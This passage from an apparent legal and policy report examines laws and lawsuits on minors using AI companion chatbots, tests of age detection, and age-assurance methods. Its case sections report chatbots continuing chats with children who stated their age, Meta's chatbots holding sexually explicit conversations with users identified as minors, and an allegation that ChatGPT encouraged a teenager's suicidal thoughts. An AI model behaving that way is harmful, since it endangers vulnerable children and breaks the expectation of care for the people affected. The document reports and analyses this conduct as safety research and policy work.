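The users' right seems the more promising argument for the companies because it doesn't require a human author. If chatbot output had no protection, a state law banning chatbots from criticizing the governor would face only the weakest test, and very few judges would accept that. Courts will therefore probably protect at least some output. That still leaves room to regulate sexual material for minors and harmful design. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) counted six suits by families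 against Character.AI and OpenAI, several of which accuse the companies of designing chatbots to create emotional dependency.

### Speech or product design

Families and legislators often argue that memory, notifications and simulated affection are product features, like a car's brakes. A rule about features might avoid strict scrutiny because it doesn't single out any idea. The best support comes from a ruling on California's law requiring a parent's consent before platforms show minors personalized social media feeds. In 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice, a technology trade group, had failed to show that such feeds are expressive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.

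TikTok, Meta and Google then brought their own cases. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules for them either. He concluded in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) that the companies had not shown a likely violation of their First Amendment rights. Stanciuc reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026) that Davila regarded the feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests, not as the companies' speech.

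In December 2025, however, a federal judge in Arkansas blocked a broader law that banned platforms from using designs, algorithms or features they know will have certain harmful effects. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that the judge found the law prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech. A law can therefore be blocked even if it regulates design features. California's law identified one feature, whereas Arkansas's covered any feature with certain effects on users, and those effects might come from what the posts say.

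The three chatbot features probably deserve different treatment. A regulator can enforce a ban on notifications after midnight by checking when the company sent them, without reading any. Memory is harder because a limit on how long a company keeps a child's conversations looks like an ordinary privacy rule but also changes what the chatbot can say the next day. To enforce a ban on simulated affection, someone has to read the replies and decide whether "I missed you" is too affectionate, which is a judgment about content even if the legislature calls the ban a design standard.

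The mirror argument also applies less well to a chatbot than to a feed. A feed ranks other people's posts based on what the user has watched, while a companion writes new sentences, usually with a personality its developer gave it. A judge could accept that choosing when to send an alert is conduct and still treat the conversation as speech.

A lawsuit over New York's SAFE for Kids Act will be another test of rules about features. The act restricts personalized feeds and overnight notifications for minors, and NetChoice has sued to block it (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

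### Warnings and other AI laws

Some child protection laws require companies to display a message. A federal judge blocked a Colorado law that would have made social media companies show warnings to minors starting in January 2026. Kiowa County Press' *NetChoice scores legal win Colorado social media warning lawsuit* quotes a NetChoice lawyer's argument that a state can't make private speakers adopt its position on "important and controversial topics". *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) reports that the group brought a similar challenge to New York's warning labels on 13 November 2026.

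A required reminder that the user is talking to software is easier to defend. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has given states more freedom to require factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commerce, and whether a companion is human is a question of fact. A required message that companions damage teenagers' friendships would be much more vulnerable to challenge, since researchers still disagree about whether they do.

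No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to a companion-chatbot law. The nearest cases are two lawsuits by xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. xAI sued Colorado over a law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that developing an AI model is itself expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. In July 2026, it also sued Minnesota over a ban on technology that makes fake nude images of real people, according to *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026).

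In September a judge refused to block the Minnesota law. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the finding that the balance of equities, which compares the harm each side would suffer if it lost the motion, "weighs heavily in favor of the state". The ruling shows that a judge may leave an AI law in force despite a free speech challenge. But a fake nude image harms an identifiable person who never agreed to it, whereas a state defending a companion law would usually have to show harm to the user who chose the conversation.

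### Which chatbot rules could survive

If courts treat chatbot output as speech, a complete ban on minors' use of companion chatbots would face much the same problems as California's game law. Research on companions is still limited, and neither the Gallup survey nor the trial by Zhao and colleagues shows that companions harm minors. Judges who found the evidence on games too weak would probably find this evidence too weak as well. A ban that exempted characters in video games or let any adult relative approve a minor's use might also look as inconsistent as California's law did.

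*Brown*'s reasoning about voluntary ratings would help the companies much less. Scalia could cite a rating system that independent surveys had tested in shops for a decade. Companion apps have no such record. Most of those in DeepSee's study had ratings that allow minors, and children can avoid the ratings altogether by using a browser. A state could reasonably argue that the gap in parents' control is no longer modest, but it would still have to prove that the gap causes harm.

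The table gives the likely position of each kind of rule, assuming that courts protect at least some chatbot output.

| Rule for chatbots | Rulings that help the state | Rulings that help challengers | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on companion use by minors | *Garcia*, weakly | *Brown* | Poor without better evidence of harm |
| Parent's consent before any use | Ohio | *Brown*, Nebraska | Depends on the circuit |
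| Age check for sexual chat | *Ginsberg*, *Paxton* | *Brown*, if the rule covers more than material obscene for minors | Good if narrow |
| Age check for every user | *Paxton*, read broadly | *Brown*, Nebraska | Uncertain |
| Limits on notifications | California feeds | Arkansas | Fairly good if the law names the feature |
| Ban on simulated affection | *Garcia*, on design defects | *Brown* | Uncertain |
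| Reminder that the chatbot is AI | Cases on factual disclosures | Colorado warnings | Good if purely factual |
| Parental dashboard | Nebraska | No direct ruling yet | Fairly good |

The Texas app-store orders aren't in the table because they didn't settle any of these questions. But while the orders remain in effect, Texas can enforce a consent rule that may turn out to be unconstitutional.

Most of the rules that are most likely to survive in court, such as those requiring dashboards, reminders or limits on notifications, change how children use a companion they can already open. Age checks for sexual chat are the main exception, and they would block minors only from that part of the service. A company that voluntarily excludes minors, as game shops did, doesn't have to satisfy any of these legal tests.

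## Tests and case records of minors on companion chatbots

Chatbot companies can exclude children without having to defend the decision in court, and most already exclude the youngest in their terms. ChatGPT, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity ban under-13s, and Google lets them use Gemini only through an account that a parent supervises. In December 2025 and January 2026, researchers posing as children aged 5 to 11 held 720 test chats with these five chatbots. The researchers gave an age, a birthday or a school grade in half of the chats, but none of the chatbots ended any chat.

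### Under-13s on five general chatbots

For this test, *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) used software that opened a chatbot's website in a private browser window, without logging in, and typed messages with a child's spelling. Some messages stated the child's age or grade, while others only hinted at the age, for example with a sum that 7-year-olds learn at school or a question about a cartoon for small children. The software then asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. The table shows how often the guess was under 13.

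| Child's age | After a direct statement | After one hint | After six hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 95% | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% | 7% |

When a child stated her age, the chatbots almost always recognized that she was a child and then continued the chat. In two of the 720 chats, the chatbot suggested that the child have a trusted adult nearby or to talk to, but neither reply mentioned a parent's permission.

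Hints revealed the age of many of the 5-year-olds but hardly any of the 11-year-olds. This is a problem for a company trying to enforce a minimum age of 13, because 11-year-olds are more likely to use chatbots than younger children are. But the last column comes from only 15 chats at each age, and a real 11-year-old would give far more than six hints over a few months.

The study accuses the chatbots of "willful ignorance", partly because they guessed an age more readily when the hints suggested a teenager or an adult than when they suggested a younger child. Some of this has a more innocent explanation. Most users are adults, so a model that assumes it is talking to an adult until told otherwise will do well with adults and badly with children. The model that writes the replies also has no control over accounts unless the company gives it some, though that doesn't excuse the companies, since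 the choice is theirs. The researchers built a demonstration chatbot on one of Google's models and simply instructed it to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13.

It is also unsettled whether a sentence typed to a chatbot gives the company actual knowledge under COPPA. The study argues that it does. Under FTC guidance, a service may have actual knowledge when a child announces her age, but only in certain circumstances.

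These were all logged-out sessions, so there was no account to close, and a child whose chat ended could have started another by reloading the page. A company can do more when the user has an account.

### Teenagers on ChatGPT

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, registered a ChatGPT account to a fictional 13-year-old. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that signing up required only a date of birth showing that the user was at least 13, and that OpenAI verified neither age nor parental consent. When the group asked about alcohol from this account, ChatGPT's answers did not appear to take the registered age into account.

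OpenAI has since changed the product. In January 2026 it began rolling out software that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and on 18 August it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested both.

To test OpenAI's age prediction, testers used ChatGPT accounts registered to adults and behaved like young teenagers. Over a week they sent about 1,000 prompts about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they repeatedly wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this, but OpenAI's system never moved an account to the teen version.

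One week is a short trial for a system that looks at behavior over time, and the result doesn't provide an error rate for real teenagers, whose accounts have longer histories. Common Sense also campaigns for tighter limits on children's use of AI. Still, the explicit statements should have been easy to catch, because the company doesn't need to predict the age of an account holder who says three times that she is 13.

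The institute also tested accounts registered to teenagers, before and after the launch of the teen version. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play, and after the launch it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. Other safeguards got worse:

- Where clinical reviewers thought that a reply should mention a crisis service, 33% of replies named a hotline before the launch and 23% afterwards.
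- Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.
- On new accounts linked to a parent, testers talked about self-harm or an eating disorder for up to an hour, and no alert reached the parent. Four alerts did arrive, all from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

A chatbot's replies to the same prompt vary, so chance could account for part of the ten-point falls. After the tests, OpenAI said alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. Fowler replied that some failures happened well after those first hours.

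As with Instagram's defaults for teenagers, none of these protections reach a 14-year-old who registered as an adult unless the company's software notices her.

### Companion apps

In October 2025, Australia's regulator, eSafety, sent formal notices requiring four companion services to say what they had done to protect children from July to September. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, all four had relied on the age users declared at sign-up, app-store ratings or both. Apple's rating restricted a child only if someone had switched on parental controls.

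| Service | Response to a user known to be under age | Safety staff | Later change in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Banned or suspended the account | 37 | Age checks, and no chat for under-18s, from early 2026 |
| Chai | None | 6.5 | Chat only for paying subscribers since March 2026 |
| Chub AI | Banned or suspended the account | 0 | Blocked the whole country in October 2025 |
| Nomi | Banned or suspended the account | 0 | Promised further age checks |

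These are the companies' own answers, and nobody opened accounts to check them. But companies have reason to make their safeguards sound good to a regulator, so the admission that Chai did nothing about users it knew were under age is probably reliable.

The notices seem to have had more effect than most measures in this field, since every service changed or promised to change something. eSafety counts Chub AI's departure among the results, but the block began on 1 October, two weeks before the formal notices, so the regulator's earlier contact with the company probably prompted it. Before it left, Chub AI showed Australians who searched for certain restricted companions a message suggesting a way around the restriction.

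Chai's subscription isn't an age check, but it does bring back payment as an obstacle.

In 2026 the regulator, eSafety, also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. Only 8% had ever used an AI companion, 5% had used Character.AI, and 2% had used a companion app meant for adults. General assistants were much more popular, and 79% of the children had used an assistant or a companion. Of those users, 54% (about 43% of all children surveyed) had used them for what eSafety calls companion-type purposes, a broad category that includes asking for advice about physical health. A smaller group, 22% of users, had chatted about their feelings or challenges in their lives. That is about 17% of all children surveyed, or about twice the share who had ever used an AI companion. A rule that kept every minor off Character.AI, Chai and Nomi would not affect most of these conversations.

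Tests of companion apps with minors' accounts have mostly examined what the chatbot says once the child has access. *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (The Markup, 2025) reports that Common Sense published an assessment of companions in April 2025 that called for a legal age limit. Neither Nomi nor Character.AI responded to the results, although Nomi has said that it condemns inappropriate use of its product and keeps working to strengthen its defenses. Five months after the assessment, Nomi still had no robust age check.

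The same spring, The Wall Street Journal reported on a months-long test in which people posing as 13- to 17-year-olds held hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, the chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conversations with users identified as minors. The test shows that Meta's system could have a minor's age and still fail to act on it, but not how often real teenagers get such replies, because the testers deliberately steered toward sex. Meta later closed its AI characters to teenagers.

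The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI* reports that Meta sent these rival chatbots thousands of prompts about crises, written from a minor's point of view. Character.AI said that this broke its terms of service. If that is right, much independent testing probably breaks them too. Unlike the FTC's undercover shoppers, who needed no permission to enter stores, researchers without Meta's lawyers might hesitate to run such tests.

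### Four ways to establish a user's age

Age assurance can work in four ways, which companies often combine:

1. Self-declaration asks for a date of birth, or for a click on a button that says "I am over 18". It costs almost nothing and works on children who are honest or who give up easily.
2. In facial estimation, the user takes a selfie or a short video. Software checks that there is a live person in front of the camera, estimates the age from the face and compares it with a pass mark. The company doesn't have to know who the person is.
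3. Behavioral prediction runs in the background. OpenAI has said that its model uses the stated age, how long the account has existed, the hours at which the user is active and patterns of use. If the score suggests a minor, or the system is unsure, the account is supposed to get the teen version. An adult can reverse this with a selfie or an identity document.
4. In a document check, the user photographs an official document. Software reads the date of birth, looks for signs of forgery and usually compares the photograph with a new selfie.

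Self-declaration of age has no technical error rate, because the only error is a false answer. Surveys of under-age accounts on Facebook and other social media give some idea of how common false answers are.

Facial age estimation is easier to measure. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six programs. On a large set of visa photographs, the best was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. With an average error of that size, estimating a 16-year-old's age as 19 is an ordinary mistake, although the average covers both adults and children and doesn't translate directly into a failure rate at 18. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported a similar problem in early results from the Australian government's 2025 trial, where software that scanned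 school students' faces estimated their age to within 18 months in 85% of cases.

Companies can allow for this by setting the pass mark higher than the legal age. If the limit is 18 and the pass mark is 21, a 17-year-old has to look at least four years older than she is to pass. Many people aged 18 to 20 will also fail, so the company has to offer them another way to prove their age, usually with a document.

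Document checks are the most accurate of the four methods for people who have documents, but a check that doesn't compare faces properly can accept an older sibling's passport. Many 13- to 15-year-olds have no official photo ID, so document checks are better at proving that someone is an adult than at distinguishing a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. They also create records that are valuable to thieves. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that an attack on a contractor might have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age appeals.

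OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often its age prediction is wrong. Common Sense's test is the best outside evidence, but it can't provide an error rate. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* reports that neither OpenAI nor Character.AI has disclosed whether it also uses its age estimation, which looks for under-18s, to enforce its ban on under-13s.

Checking a date of birth, a selfie or a document can stop a child before the first conversation. Predicting age from behavior requires some use of the chatbot, so the service has to let the child in first and move her later.

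### What small errors do to a million users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and a tenth of them are minors. Its age prediction misses 10% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors. These rates are invented, but a company would probably be pleased with them.

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Treated as adults | 10,000 | 855,000 |
| Flagged as minors | 90,000 | 45,000 |

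The system lets 10,000 minors use the adult version. It flags 135,000 people, and a third of them are adults:

45,000 ÷ (90,000 + 45,000) = 33%

The share is this high even though the system wrongly flags only one adult in twenty, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. If only 2% of a service's users were minors, the same error rates would make adults 73% of the people flagged.

Flagging accounts on weaker evidence catches more minors but also more adults. If missing only 5% of minors meant flagging 10% of adults, 5,000 minors would get through instead of 10,000, but 90,000 adults would have to prove their age instead of 45,000. Some of those adults would leave, which hurts the company directly. The harm from missing a minor falls mostly on the child and her family, unless a law or a lawsuit changes that.

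The 10% miss rate is also per account. If all 90,000 flagged minors opened a second account and the system again missed a tenth, another 9,000 would go undetected. The real number might be lower, because a child who chats like a 12-year-old on one account will probably do so on the next. It might also be higher, because some will learn to hide their age.

In the FTC's last undercover shopper survey, national game chains sold M-rated games to 13% of the shoppers. Age prediction that missed 10% of minors would therefore do about as well as those stores' cashiers, and much better than a sign-up page that accepts any date of birth.

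### Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Before the cutoff, it limited their chats to two hours a day and then lowered the limit. Minors could keep their accounts and use other features, such as making stories and videos with characters. The company planned to use its own prediction model and checks by an outside company to find minors who had claimed to be adults.

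Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes Character.AI describing these measures as "extraordinary steps for our company" and more conservative in many respects than those of its peers. That was fair, since few popular chatbots had removed their main feature for everyone under 18. Character.AI acted after several families had sued it, so its decision was voluntary only in that no court or statute had ordered it. The game shops' 2003 promise was voluntary in much the same way.

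Ending minors' access took longer than the announcement suggested. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports a sworn declaration in which the chief executive said the company spent several months restricting minors before it cut them off. In Australia, minors lost the chat feature in early 2026.

It is hard to tell what those users did next. Character.AI had over 20 million monthly users according to a complaint that Kentucky filed in January 2026, and about 12 million according to the October declaration, though it's unclear whether the company measured the 12 million before or after the change. Some of that fall of about 8 million may be minors leaving, but they can't explain most of it unless many had registered as adults. State attorneys general say that 2.1 million US accounts had a declared age under 18, according to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai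 faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a less established source, gives a total of more than 21.6 million US accounts from the same filing. If the two figures cover the same period, declared minors were about a tenth of accounts. The same share of 20 million monthly users would be about 2 million.

The 2.1 million figure excludes every child who gave an adult's date of birth. The attorneys general warned that the company may have recorded some children's data as adults' data. Those children would have kept access to open-ended chat in November 2025 unless the company's software identified them as minors.

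Minors may be able to regain open-ended chat by opening a second account with an adult's date of birth, which worked in DeepSee's test, published in July 2026.

In the Australian survey of 2026, 8% of children had ever used a companion and 4% had used one in the past four weeks, which gives a rough idea of whether use continued after the withdrawal. Character.AI had been the most popular companion by far, so some of that 4% may have moved to other apps, re-registered as adults or used the features still open to them. The survey can't distinguish between these groups, and there is no comparable figure from before the withdrawal.

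No published study seems to have followed Character.AI's under-18 users through the change. The company's records could show how many declared minors became inactive, and how many devices with a minor's account soon had an adult's account too. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 protection on 12 October 2026, and those records are now an asset in the bankruptcy. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that the chats of 2.1 million minors were due for auction on 1 December.

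Voluntary limits on minors may also not survive a bankruptcy sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports the states' concern that the company's limits are incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them. The states want any buyer to use effective age checks. If no buyer wants to continue the service, the company will close it, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

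Excluding minors does not appear to have caused the bankruptcy. Monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to about $2.5 million in August 2026, and subscription revenue was also much higher than in early 2024. But the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because of computing and staff costs. Rijo adds that lawsuits and regulators had scared off investors.

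### How minors in the court cases got in

Lawsuits and regulators' decisions give more detail about individual children than any survey, but most of that detail comes from one side. The table covers three lawsuits and one regulatory case. The ages at first use are allegations from the families' complaints.

| Case | Age at first use | Minimum age in the terms | Apple's rating at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
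| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | 14 | 13 | 12+ |
| *A.F. v. Character Technologies* | 9 (the younger of two children) | 13 | 12+ |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | 16 | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | 12+ |
| Italy's case against Replika's maker | No individual child | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | 17+ |

In *Garcia*, a Florida mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that the company's chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. The parties settled before any court tested those claims.

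According to the complaint, the boy began using Character.AI soon after he turned 14, when the company's terms accepted 13-year-olds and Apple's store rated the app 12+. Even an accurate age check would have admitted him. The app's rating rose to 17+ only in mid-2024, after his death. Of the four control points, only his parents tried to restrict him. The complaint says that they sometimes took his phone away as discipline and that he found other devices. They were trying to limit his phone use and, according to the suit, didn't know what the app was.

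Age checks matter more in *A.F.*, which two Texas families filed in December 2024. The complaint alleges that one child, a girl, was 9 when she downloaded Character.AI and probably registered as someone older. If so, the maker's check failed, and even a correctly configured phone might not have helped if its limit was 12+. Kentucky's complaint alleges more broadly that Character.AI's age gate and content filters were ineffective or easy to bypass, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

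*Raine* concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, that he later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts, and that it encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that no one intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

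OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms, which required under-18s to have a parent's permission, but OpenAI didn't check for that permission. A rule like this relies on parents to control access without informing them, and most wouldn't have known to object. Torney (2025), of Common Sense Media, told the Senate that about seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots and that only 37% of their parents knew.

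As in *Garcia*, the boy was old enough to use the product under the company's rules. Knowing his age accurately could have helped only if the company had used it to give him a different service or to contact his parents. OpenAI added parental alerts and a teen version after the suit, but Common Sense's tests suggest that those safeguards still depend a good deal on the account and the circumstances.

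In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. It found that both major app stores rated Replika for ages 17 and over, but sign-up asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. Replika didn't block users even when they said they were minors. Parents could have acted on the store rating, but Luka had no age check to enforce it.

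In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million for breaches of data protection law, including the lack of a proper legal basis for using people's data and an inadequate privacy notice, and for Replika's earlier lack of age checks. Replika had introduced an age check by the time of the fine, but the authority still considered it deficient in several respects. The Garante didn't have to show that a particular child had used Replika or come to harm, so its case was much easier to prove than a lawsuit over a death. For the same reason, its decision doesn't show how many Italian children were using the app or how many stopped.

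## New companion-chatbot laws and the older mechanisms they copy

Italy's regulator acted against Replika under a general data protection law, but American states are now passing laws written specifically for chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists laws already in effect in California, New York and Hawaii, and laws in nine other states that take effect in 2027. None of them appears to require an age rating. Most instead borrow from COPPA and protect minors only once a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. California and New York have since passed second, stricter laws.

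| Law | Takes effect | When a user gets a minor's protections | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | The company knows she is a minor | Anyone injured by a violation |
| California SB 1119 | 1 January 2027, most duties from 1 July 2027 | Always, unless the company determines that she is an adult | Public prosecutors; for some violations, a harmed child or her parent |
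| New York S 9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Always, unless a permitted age check shows that she is an adult | Attorney general |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | 1 January 2027 | The company knows or has reason to believe she is a minor | Attorney general |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | 1 January 2027 | The company knows she is a minor, and it must estimate every user's age | Attorney general, in the bill as introduced |
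| Georgia SB 540 | 1 July 2027 | The company knows or reasonably should have known she was a minor | Attorney general |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 2027 | The company knows or has reason to believe she is a minor | Injured individuals |

In Oregon, an injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions*. In New York or Connecticut, a parent can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the new state law. Attorneys general can sometimes sue without a chatbot law. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their existing consumer protection laws, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

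### From knowing a child's age to having to check it

California's SB 243 required companies to do three things for users they knew were minors: disclose that the chatbot was AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Like COPPA, it therefore gave companies an incentive not to find out which users were minors.

Other states have weakened this incentive by requiring less knowledge. Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* applies if a company "reasonably should have known" that a user was a minor. In Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), a "reason to believe" is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* suggests that companies may therefore have to consider clues in the conversation. When Common Sense Media's testers repeatedly told ChatGPT that they were 13, their accounts stayed in the adult version. OpenAI would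 find that hard to defend under either wording.

But Connecticut also protects a company that had reason to believe a user was an adult. If a 12-year-old gives 1995 as her year of birth, the company has one such reason, but her questions about sixth-grade homework suggest she is a child. The act doesn't specify which evidence should prevail. Its test is what the company had reason to believe before it provided the companion, which helps the company in the first session but probably much less by the fortieth.

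The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which companies must estimate the age of every user, with or without an account, by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. The duties toward minors still depend on whether a company knows that a user is a minor, but it can't avoid knowing by never asking. It could still choose a weak method, though rules that Colorado's attorney general proposed in August 2026 may limit that. Georgia requires an age check only before a user reaches a feature that may generate sexually explicit content. This resembles the state laws on pornography sites, and a 10-year-old could confide in a companion every night without an age check.

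California's SB 1119 reverses the incentive to avoid learning users' ages. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a company either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Those include sessions of at most an hour, a total of two hours a day and no memory of earlier conversations. The company can't relax these settings until it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. Few companies will want to cut off paying adults after two hours, so most will probably check ages.

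New York's second law reaches a similar result less directly. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companies from providing twelve "unsafe" features unless two conditions hold: the user is not someone the company knows to be a minor, and the company has used a permitted method to establish this. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York business group's memo on an earlier version, objected that the age check contradicts the bill's own "actual knowledge" standard. The two fit together awkwardly, but a company that checks nobody's age fails the second condition for every user, so not knowing users' ages doesn't protect it. Unless the attorney general's rules provide otherwise, a user's own statement about her age counts only if she says she is a minor.

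SB 1119 also makes excluding children much less work for a company than admitting them. A company that excludes them must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it avoids the risk assessments, design rules and audits. General websites banned under-13s after COPPA for much the same reason. California's age check is supposed to require more than a date of birth in many cases, so bans under SB 1119 could keep out more children than those earlier bans did, including a 16-year-old who uses an assistant for chemistry.

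SB 1119 seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. On 1 January 2027 it deletes the protections that SB 243 gave to known minors, but most of the new ones don't start until 1 July. On a plain reading, California companies will have to determine ages during those months without owing minors any special treatment. A child can't sue over a missing age check. Private lawsuits cover only failures in the protections themselves, such as the crisis protocol or the default settings, and the child must have suffered actual harm.

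### Age signals and the browser

For app-based chatbots, SB 1119 relies on the age signals that operating systems must send from January 2027. Eichen and Leong explain that a company mostly has to request the signal and attach it to the user's account. The Colorado General Assembly (2026) has passed its own age-signal act, with the same penalties per affected minor as California's and the same protection for stores that make a good-faith effort.

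SB 1119 also covers access through a browser, which the app-store laws don't cover. If there is no usable signal, the company must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. According to Eichen and Leong, the attorney general's proposed regulations under that law accept facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm a user's age group without revealing anything else, but reject self-declaration. The attorney general was due to finish the regulations by the end of 2026.

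Under the combined rules, a 14-year-old who claimed to be 30 when she set up her phone will pass as an adult in a company's app, but the company should ask her for a face scan or a document on its website. Access has so far been easier through a browser than through an app, but the reverse may become true at companies that comply with SB 1119. Someone running a companion site alone from abroad has less reason to comply, and a prosecutor would have to find the site before taking action.

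Under SB 1119, companies that let people use a chatbot without logging in will also have to check those users' ages or give them the children's version, even if they never mention their age.

Privacy critics most dislike these web checks. CCIA (2026), the trade group that also challenged Texas's app-store law, asked Georgia's governor to veto SB 540. It warned that companies holding identity documents or biometric data become "a prime target for identity theft", and that government officials could also gain access to the data. The theft of Discord users' identity photographs shows that the first risk is real.

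Legislators have tried to reduce the risk, some more carefully than others. New York requires companies to delete age-check data immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it. Companies must also offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification or that lets the user stay anonymous to the company. Georgia is less strict, allowing companies to keep the data for 24 hours or any longer period the law permits.

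None of this fully answers the objection about adults' access. An adult who refuses to be scanned will presumably get the children's version, or no access if the company excludes minors. Someone who wants to talk to a chatbot about an abusive marriage may have good reason not to give the company a passport first.

### When a parent doesn't answer

Connecticut, Colorado and Georgia require companies to offer families tools for managing privacy, screen time or account settings. These are ordinary parental controls. A company complies by building them, even if no one turns them on, and few parents have used similar tools on social media.

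SB 1119 depends less on parents. By default, memory and notifications are off and time limits are on. Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. A child whose parent never responds can still use the chatbot for two hours a day, with memory off. A parental control that the parent had to switch on would leave that child unprotected, and a consent rule would shut the child out or tempt them to lie.

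The law lets users aged 16 and 17 return to a stored conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. Companies must let parents of younger children disable access altogether. They must also promote the controls and, by 2028, test whether samples of children and parents can find and use them. These requirements are sensible because setting up controls on several platforms currently takes hours.

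SB 1119 defines a parent as a parent or legal guardian, but it doesn't specify how a company should check that a linked account belongs to one. A 15-year-old would probably need to link an adult's account, but that adult could be an 18-year-old brother.

The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill from Senators Cruz and Schatz, would depend much more heavily on parents. Protzmann reports that it would require verifiable parental consent before 13- to 17-year-olds could use a chatbot, and family accounts for younger children. This would extend COPPA's consent rule to teenagers, who are much better than young children at getting round it. The bill would also let parents monitor the conversation history, which neither OpenAI nor Meta offers them now. Monitoring would help some parents notice a crisis in time, but it would also deprive some teenagers of a private place to ask for help. SB 1119 is more careful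 about involving parents. If a company thinks a child is at imminent risk of suicide, it can connect her directly to a crisis line, and it should not alert a linked parent if the alert could put her in serious danger.

### Rules about how the chatbot behaves

Many of the new rules limit what a chatbot does when a child is using it, and don't require anyone to turn the child away. A few are so easy to follow that a company can apply them to all users without determining their ages. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), Connecticut, Washington and Georgia require chatbots to remind minors every hour, and adults every three hours, that they are talking to AI. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that hourly reminders could become the practical default if companies treat all users alike.

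Other rules would change the product so much that companies will want to limit them to minors. SB 1119 lists fourteen kinds of chatbot behavior that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. These include claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child, praising her excessively, encouraging her to rely on the chatbot for emotional support and suggesting that she needs to come back often.

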